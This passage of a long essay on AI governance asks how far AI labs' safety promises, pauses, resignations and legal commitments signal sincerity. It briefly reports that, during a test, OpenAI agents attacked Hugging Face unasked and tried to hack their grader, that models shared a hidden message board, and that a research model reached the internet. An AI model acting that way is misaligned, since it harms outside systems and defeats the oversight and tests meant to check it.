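Moonshot's choice to leave out cyberattack knowledge is more meaningful because anyone can download its models, so it cannot ban a user who misuses a copy. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Leaving out the knowledge is harder to undo, although a determined attacker could still train the model on cyberattack material.

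An insincere company might still have done the same. Most customers do not buy a model for its hacking skills, so a company that feared foreign bans would find a modest cut in those skills an easy way to look responsible. Even after the cut, the model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 per cent on the same test. A company determined to avoid helping attackers might have delayed the release or kept the model on its own servers.

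Outsiders can test the published model, but they must rely on Moonshot for the score of the version it did not release. The company has not obviously lost customers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among downloadable models on one independent index. Moonshot's choice should raise an observer's opinion of the company a little. A similar cut in a model whose buyers care about the lost ability should raise it more.

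### Staff who resign

Individuals sometimes risk a much larger share of their wealth than companies do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because of a "loss of confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" (quoted in Voss, 2026, *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*). OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and its documents warned that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Press reports valued his shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

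An employee who cared little about warning the public could have signed, and because the agreement was confidential, signing would not have been embarrassing. This is close to separation in signalling theory, because the money was an equally large loss for anyone who refused, but only someone who wanted to speak freely gained anything by refusing.

Kokotajlo kept his shares. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, and it released former staff from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Keeping the shares does not weaken Kokotajlo's signal, because he had every reason to expect to lose them when he refused to sign.

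His refusal also gave the public better evidence. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could learn nothing from a former employee's silence, because contented and worried people alike had signed away the right to complain. Once OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, silence became at least mild evidence that they had nothing terrible to report.

What Jacob Coxon lost by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to establish. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote when he resigned that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He accused them of caring more about beating each other than about safety, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Departing staff usually keep the shares they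 have earned and lose the rest, but no public account gives the size of his holding. He gave up a well-paid job, though he could probably find a similar one.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier resignations. The two took a greater risk than Coxon in one respect, because they still had jobs to lose. If Anthropic lets them stay and keep talking, that will count slightly in its favour, since a company trying to hide a problem would want them gone.

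A resignation is usually clearer evidence than an executive's warning. An employee who resigns loses pay immediately and cannot easily return, whereas a chief executive who warns that AI could be catastrophic keeps his salary, shares and control of the company. Staff have also seen how the company treats safety, and they have less reason than its leaders to present the company favourably.

People who leave AI companies can also benefit from doing so. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Sanders endorsed his concerns. Kokotajlo founded a non-profit and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape human control. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in May 2024, and within two weeks he joined Anthropic, its closest rival. Amodei and his colleagues gained the most. They left OpenAI wanting a more cautious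 approach to AI and founded Anthropic, which has made them billionaires.

None of them could be sure of such rewards when they left, and most people who resign on principle never attract an audience of millions. But an opportunist with a good network might reasonably expect a new job or some fame, so an observer should subtract those expected rewards from what the person gave up. Kokotajlo's expected loss was still large, because no job offer or audience was likely to replace most of his family's savings. A researcher who moves straight to a competitor on similar pay may lose almost nothing.

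Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes the companies are reckless, but he could still be wrong, and many colleagues who saw the same projects stayed. Some may have thought the danger was smaller, and others may have been waiting for the share sale. Their reasons would be easier to tell apart if AI companies let staff keep their earned shares and speak freely whether they stayed or left.

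## How should the 2026 calls to slow AI development be read?

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei, the head of the company he had left, also called for AI development to slow down. He published his essay on 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. As far as outsiders know, none of them has since stopped training its strongest models for longer than 11 days.

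A company can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, so its failure to stop is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, every important developer to take part, and governments to impose it if the companies refused. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering X.AI, his new AI company, in Nevada.

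No major lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, but also that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done much of what the signatories asked for without committing to it. When Musk launched xAI in July, he said he would pause the development of very advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, that November.

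Musk's signature was poor evidence of his intentions. The six-month pause proposed in the letter would have stopped OpenAI and given his own company, which had no model near the limit, time to catch up. Leaders who feared AI and leaders who wanted to hold back OpenAI would both have signed it. His $10 million gift for AI safety research in 2015 is better evidence that he was worried.

Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and could have used a pause to catch up, so his lack of interest then makes his 2026 call to slow down slightly more credible.

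### What Amodei asked for

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories wanted governments and companies to develop the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and every country was under pressure not to slow down alone (The Decoder summarizes the text).

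Pachocki soon went further, writing that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the labs have common safety standards.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and also tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

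His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
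- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to verify them.

The evaluators were the only commitment. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he gave no figure for how much slower progress should be. Anthropic could therefore release a stronger model the next week without contradicting him. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not say that Anthropic would delay its models for any amount of time on its own.

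Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company has a selfish reason to want a limit on everyone's speed, because the limit preserves its lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But companies further back can also gain from a slowdown, because it gives them time to catch up. Altman and Musk could have had that in mind when they endorsed Amodei's essay, or they could have just agreed with it.

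### The China condition

The condition about China is the hardest to meet. Amodei argues that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger, and he wants America to keep restricting exports to China during negotiations. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that is much less than an agreement on the pace of AI development. If such an agreement is unlikely, an industry leader risks little by promising to slow down once it is reached.

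In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but called the argument about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how far ahead China would have to be, in which abilities and for how long, before the lead became dangerous.

A newsletter essay, *America First*, raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, because no other country can now build models as strong. The case for global coordination depends on the belief that China would otherwise overtake the United States. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models. If Chinese companies depend heavily on those outputs, an American slowdown would slow them too. They would still narrow the gap, so this argument supports a short American slowdown better than a long one.

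### Sacks's test

David Sacks, who was the White House's adviser on AI until March and now chairs a presidential council on science and technology, told the companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he objected to Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rivals could discuss safety, replying that the companies wanted it "so you can form a cartel". He thought market pressure and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, already disciplined them.

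Sacks's reply implies that if the companies mean it, they will slow down without being given anything. The table shows how a sincere company could fail that test, using invented numbers for how good each outcome is for a company with one rival.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A worried company slows | 10 | 0 |
| A worried company races | 6 | 3 |
| An opportunist slows | 5 | 0 |
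| An opportunist races | 10 | 3 |

The worried company fears an accident, so its best outcome is for both companies to slow down. The opportunist's best outcome is to race ahead while its rival slows. But each would rather both slow down than both race, with payoffs of 10 versus 3 for the worried company and 5 versus 3 for the opportunist. A shared slowdown benefits the opportunist because it can spend less on its next model while still selling the current one. Both companies can therefore sincerely call for a general slowdown.

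Both companies also race if they expect the rival to race, because 3 is better than 0. Both then fail Sacks's test, so failing it is no evidence of insincerity. Passing it would be remarkable, because the company would be accepting a loss that even the worried company in the table avoids.

Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties end up worse off because each acts in its own interest. Strictly, that fits only the opportunist, which does better by racing whatever its rival does. The worried company is in an assurance game, in which it will slow if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If it puts the chance that its rival will slow at *p*, slowing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Two worried companies could therefore race each other for years because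 each underestimated the chance that the other would slow.

If both companies are worried, policy only needs to give each a reliable way to see what the other is doing. If one is an opportunist, policy must also include a penalty, worth more than 5 in this example, to stop it from racing while its rival slows.

Sacks was right that no law prevents a company from slowing down on its own. But he suggested that the companies "agree", which competition law may forbid, and he cannot promise that prosecutors would leave them alone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since competition law exists because rivals profit from restricting supply together. Permission to discuss safety tests would be much less useful to a cartel than permission to agree on release dates. European companies cannot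 request a similar exemption, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Liability also restrains companies less than Sacks suggested. A company can be sued only for harm that has already happened, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed its assets. OpenAI had testified that spring in support of a state bill that would limit developers' liability for such harm.

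Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. He briefed two House committees in early December and then appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Amodei's plan threatens both Nvidia's chip sales to AI companies and its hopes of selling more chips to China. Because Huang has so much to lose, his opposition is no guide to whether the plan is wise, but it does suggest that he thinks Congress might act on some of it.

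### Unilateral steps that would still be informative

A company that will not slow down alone can still do things an opportunist would avoid. Suppose both companies in the table sign an agreement to slow down. The worried company would not want to cheat, because racing would cut its payoff from 10 to 6, so it would lose little by admitting inspectors. The opportunist plans to cheat and would lose 5 if inspectors prevented it. Admitting inspectors early, before any agreement exists, is therefore a costly signal in Spence's sense.

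Inspectors cannot distinguish a leader who is frightened of AI from one who only wants to preserve a lead, because both would be happy with a general slowdown and would comply with it. A legislator deciding whether an agreement would hold therefore doesn't need to know which kind of leader Amodei is.

A company with a lead can also give up part of it and stay ahead. If Anthropic were four months ahead of its nearest rival, it could use one of them for extra safety work and still be ahead. Sacks's reply is therefore stronger against the leading company than against one that is struggling to keep up. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. A much smaller promise, such as a month's extra testing for each major model, would have been easier to keep.

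A company could also make a conditional promise that names the rivals, the size of the slowdown and the date. For example, it could promise to cut the computing power it uses for training by a third once three named rivals did the same. An opportunist might sign in the hope that the condition would never be met, but if the rivals signed too, it would have no excuse not to slow down. None of the AI companies appears to have published such a promise.

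Anthropic has acted on independent evaluation. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Amodei's version of the idea gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

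Altman promised on 12 September to match this. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI admitted more organizations than Anthropic, but because the scope is agreed, it is unclear whether any of them can look wherever it likes. Sacks has questioned METR's independence, and METR's staff do depend on the companies for access.

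If 60 per cent of worried companies and 30 per cent of opportunistic ones would have admitted evaluators on these terms, an observer who was 50 per cent confident that a company was worried should become 67 per cent confident after it admits them. The company's response to a damaging report would be better evidence. An observer could then see how much the company removed from the report, how long it asked the evaluators to wait before publishing, and whether it let them back in afterwards.

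### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI has stopped training twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. By then, the Hugging Face attack had led to the discovery that OpenAI had trained models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Prolonged alarm over the attack presumably explains the pause.

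From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that it now trains its strongest models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In Quek's terms the pauses are sunk costs. They are better evidence than Altman's endorsement of Amodei's essay, which required him to give up nothing. But both pauses followed a failure in OpenAI's own controls, and a company that cared only about its reputation would also want to fix that failure before its models attacked somebody else. Eleven days is about 3 per cent of a year, while Amodei was talking about gaining a year or two. The pauses show that OpenAI will stop briefly when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are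 much weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that seemed to be working.

OpenAI also delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Around the same time, Altman told staff that the company was considering slowing down.

### Releases, contracts and shares

Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. The releases were consistent with the leaders' calls, which asked for limits on everyone without promising that either company would limit itself alone.

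Release dates are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some want to keep such models for internal use, and others question whether to train new ones at all. A company that kept its best model inside would look cautious to customers, but it could use that model to build the next one faster. Since Amodei's main fear is AI that builds better AI, outsiders would need evaluators inside the company to tell whether it had slowed down.

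In late November Amodei proposed a law with a speed limit on this process, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. This limit is more specific than anything in the September essay, and the embedded evaluators should be able to check it. Anthropic's use of the limit is informative only if the company would otherwise have moved faster.

Anthropic's spending suggests that it is not preparing to slow down. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The bills for contracts like these fall due whether or not Anthropic trains a new model. It could still slow down and use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments, but the contracts make that more expensive each year.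 A leader who expected to slow down soon would have wanted contracts that were easy to cancel, but the published total does not show how many of them are.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, two months after its chief executive called for slower progress. The call evidently did not deter investors, who may have doubted that a slowdown would happen or thought that a slowdown by every lab at once would not hurt the company's profits.

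A company's private requests often reveal more than an essay does. A draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz is sympathetic to slowing down and credits Anthropic with taking very costly stands, so his doubts carry some weight.

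Amodei also rejected a complete stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". As with Philip Morris's 1954 promise to stop business, the company itself would decide whether the condition was met. The two promises are worded alike, but Amodei publishes evidence of danger that Philip Morris would have kept private.

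### A limit on how well models predict text

By early October some people wanted to limit how capable models could become, as well as how fast they improved. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found that such a cap was the main topic at The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and non-profits. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki proposed a way to measure such a limit. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, noted that the essay came while an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unsettling many in the industry. Eight days after the essay, Altman and Brockman called for agreed limits in their joint statement.

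Pachocki's measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it before the later stages of training, on internal code kept out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the "loss", or logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the proposal, no lab would cross a first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

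Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference arose after the stage that perplexity measures. If labs limited only perplexity, Kaplan argued, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He also pointed out that each lab tests its models on its own code, so one lab's 0.80 is not comparable with another's. A lab could exploit this by testing on unusually messy code, which would raise its loss and make its model look further from the limit.

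These objections are good regardless of who made them. If Kaplan had only wanted to block the idea, he would have had little reason to publish Anthropic's figures, offer to collaborate, or bring in outside evaluators, whom the OpenAI proposals leave out. The exchange is therefore mildly encouraging about both companies, though it also shows that much of the proposal can't yet be enforced.

| Term | Could an outsider check it? |
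|---|---|
| A lab's perplexity | Yes, if someone independent ran one secret test on every lab's models |
| The first limit | Not yet, because nobody has published a figure |
| The monitoring milestone | Not until the labs define it |
| Adequate safeguards | Only by judgement, so it matters who judges |

A ceiling on capability would hold back the leading lab most at first, because the others could keep improving until they reached it. A limit on speed, which Amodei favours, would keep the labs in their current order. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, each company's proposal therefore suits its own position, but only slightly, because OpenAI would also be among the first to reach a ceiling, and its investors would then own data centres that it could not use to train stronger models. Labs outside the agreement, including any in China that did not sign, would gain.

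A slowdown would also hurt some people outside the industry. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, a slowdown of a year or two would delay cures until it was too late for some patients, but it would also lower the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including them.

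## What would make such promises costly to break?

Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely, but nobody outside Anthropic could hold him to it. A promise is more costly to break when outsiders can detect a breach and have the power and a reason to penalize it. Researchers have proposed several ways to give outsiders that power, and lawmakers have enacted a few.

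### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The company would sign the contract with a body that distributes the money, and that body could sue if the company did not pay. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford published the proposal, and OpenAI was one of its funders.

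The payment depends on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. In the report's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
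| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company would owe about $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates only as an illustration. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco would have owed anything. The Future of Life Institute points out that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the 1 per cent threshold.

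Signing would therefore cost little at first. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, they put the cost of signing at about $650 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

The legal case for the clause depends on this low expected cost. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests and courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. Courts there use the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 per cent of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide. A very profitable signatory's payments would exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the decision by what the directors could expect when they made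 it. They compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, so $5 billion would have been absurd pay, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

A leader who already intends to share an enormous profit loses nothing by promising to, but one who intends to keep it would lose the whole payment. The clause is therefore a costly signal in Spence's sense, provided that courts enforce it. But $650 million may be less than an insincere leader would gain in goodwill, easier hiring and protection from hostile politicians, and then both leaders would sign. A signature would be more informative from a company close to such profits, but that company would also be more reluctant to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies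 should sign early.

Rivals may have a further reason to sign together. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a model in which companies gain from joining such a clause in many situations, partly because competing for a smaller prize gives them less reason to neglect safety.

No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus whether any would do so by 2025. The 121 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent, and none did. OpenAI's profit cap was the nearest equivalent until the company removed it. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund can also grow as the company does, but only if the board chooses to add shares.

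### How a company could get out of it

A company might try to move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by applying the contract to the whole corporate group. If the company sold its technology to an outsider instead, the sale price would count as profit.

Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, doubted that any windfall clause could be drafted well enough to hold up. His 2020 critique, which O'Keefe posted with his permission as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022), imagines a company with $11 trillion in annual profits. Such a company would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year, while the people who drafted the contract years earlier might have had $10 million, a millionth as much. When McDonald's sued two British campaigners for libel, it reportedly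 spent several million dollars against their £30,000, a ratio of well under 1,000 to 1.

Leike made up his figures for illustration. At the rates in the table, and with the same world product, his company would owe about $1.7 trillion. The company could still justify hiring many lawyers to avoid paying that much, but each extra lawyer would help less than the last, and whoever was due the money would have good reason to fight for it. O'Keefe suggested naming a single recipient and making the company pay the recipient's legal costs.

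A law student's post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, raises a more awkward difficulty in English law. A company might break the contract shortly before the windfall, for example by selling its most promising technology. The recipient could then claim only for the lost chance of a windfall, and a judge who thought that chance was "remote speculation" might award nothing. If a company expected to owe $488 billion and saw a 50 per cent chance that a court would make it pay in full for a breach, breaking the contract would cost it $244 billion on average, plus legal fees. A company that cared only about money would therefore break it.

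One remedy the student suggests is promising shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as unique and are therefore more willing to order a company to hand them over. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement, in which a charity holds bonds it can exchange for shares once the company earns windfall profits.

Courts also cannot help someone who sues too late. In 2026 Musk sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Altman and asked a court to restore OpenAI's non-profit structure, but the jury found that he had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter May 2026* (2026).

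### Laws against false safety claims

California's SB 53 attaches penalties to safety promises whether or not a company has signed a contract. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The largest developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

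California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, employees who report problems have legal protection and can sue a company that retaliates.

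The law makes some company statements more informative. When a large developer announces that it has run the tests in its framework, the claim is no longer cheap talk, because some employees know whether it is true and a lie could lead to a lawsuit. This effect is much weaker for promises that a company leaves out of its framework.

Legislators weakened these provisions before the bill passed. A California Assembly analysis records that they cut the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which is not in the final law.

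The good-faith exemption could matter in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing that model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law, watchdog claims* (2026)). If a rule is ambiguous, a company can argue that it honestly believed it was complying. That argument is a defence against a charge of making a false statement, but not of breaking the framework. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation.

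Companies may also be able to rely on the federal government to free them from state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2026). If the task force succeeded against California's SB 53, the companies' frameworks would again be voluntary in that state.

### What investors and customers can enforce

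Anthropic and SpaceX came under stricter securities rules when they sold shares to the public, as Google had long before. A listed company must tell investors about its major risks and may not mislead them about anything important to the value of its shares. If it breaks these rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalize it and shareholders can sue for their losses. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft after a fatal crash, and its former chief executive paid $1 million. By comparison, California can fine an AI company at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

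Promises are much harder to enforce than statements of fact. A 1995 law protects companies from shareholder lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", such as forecasts and plans, if the companies include meaningful warnings about what could turn out differently. Even without such warnings, shareholders must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Congress wanted companies to be able to publish forecasts without being sued whenever one proved wrong.

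A company could therefore write that it intends to delay any model that fails its safety tests, but that competition may change its plans. If it later released such a model, shareholders who sued would have little chance of winning. They would have a better case if the company had said that a model passed tests it failed. The 1995 protection does not cover a company's first public share sale, but courts often excuse forecasts there too if specific warnings accompany them. Courts also tend to dismiss claims like "we take safety seriously" as too vague for any investor to rely on.

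Shareholders also can't be relied on to protect other people's safety. To win damages, they generally have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out. A company that secretly abandoned an expensive safety rule might become more profitable, and its shareholders would have no loss to sue over unless someone exposed the change or an accident happened.

Customers have separate protection against deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that would mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice, and the states have similar laws. For example, a company could break these laws by falsely advertising that child psychologists had tested its chatbot. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, and the company can face heavy penalties for violating it. Facebook paid $5 billion in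 2019 for violating a 2012 order about users' privacy.

This works best for claims that help to sell a product. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to stop training if its models reach some level of danger, so a company that broke such a promise could argue that it had not deceived any customers. It could also avoid the problem by leaving the promise out of its advertisements.

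### Promises that depend on rivals or tests

A company that fears losing to its rivals could promise to slow down if they also slow down. But if three companies each promise to slow once the other two have slowed, all three can keep their promises by doing nothing. If each instead promises to slow once the other two have signed the same promise, all three are committed when the last one signs. Governments used a similar rule for the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, which took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

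The companies also need someone to decide whether each is complying, because otherwise any of them could excuse its own violations by accusing a rival of cheating. They could appoint an inspector in advance and agree to accept the findings. A contract would let them sue one another, but only if competition law allowed the agreement. An inspector could check a company's computing power more easily than whether it had kept a general promise to be careful.

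"If-then" commitments depend on test results. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave an example in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The "if" is a model that would give a malicious person with a college education but no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the company must make the model reliably refuse to help and protect the model's files from terrorists. If it could not do both, it would neither release the model nor keep a copy.

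Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about AI could accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon would expect it to bring in safeguards soon, while a sceptic would expect it to require little beyond some testing. A company's agreement is therefore weak evidence about its character, because a company that thought the condition would not be met for many years would expect to give up little by signing.

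Testing Karnofsky's example directly would mean giving such people the model and seeing whether they could build the weapon, which nobody could allow. Testers use safer substitutes, such as laboratory work on harmless organisms or biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier questions presumably cannot do the real task. But a model can also fail because testers did not prompt it skilfully, and a company that wants to avoid having to take the action it promised has little reason to find better testers.

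Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted outside audits and eventually regulation. He also suggested that early versions of the commitments could include an escape clause that applies when a developer without them is close to building a more capable model. The clause would protect a careful company from being overtaken, but it would also release the company from its promise when competition makes it hardest to keep.

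The parties to a contract can also agree to remove a condition. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board limit Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By April 2026 the clause was no longer in effect (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). A contract meant to benefit the public therefore needs a party that represents the public and can refuse changes, as the attorneys general can under their agreements with OpenAI.

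### Checking without revealing secrets

All these devices depend on someone finding out what a company has done. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, treats this as a research problem. He argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that without believable evidence of good conduct, companies and countries will assume their rivals are cutting corners and do the same.

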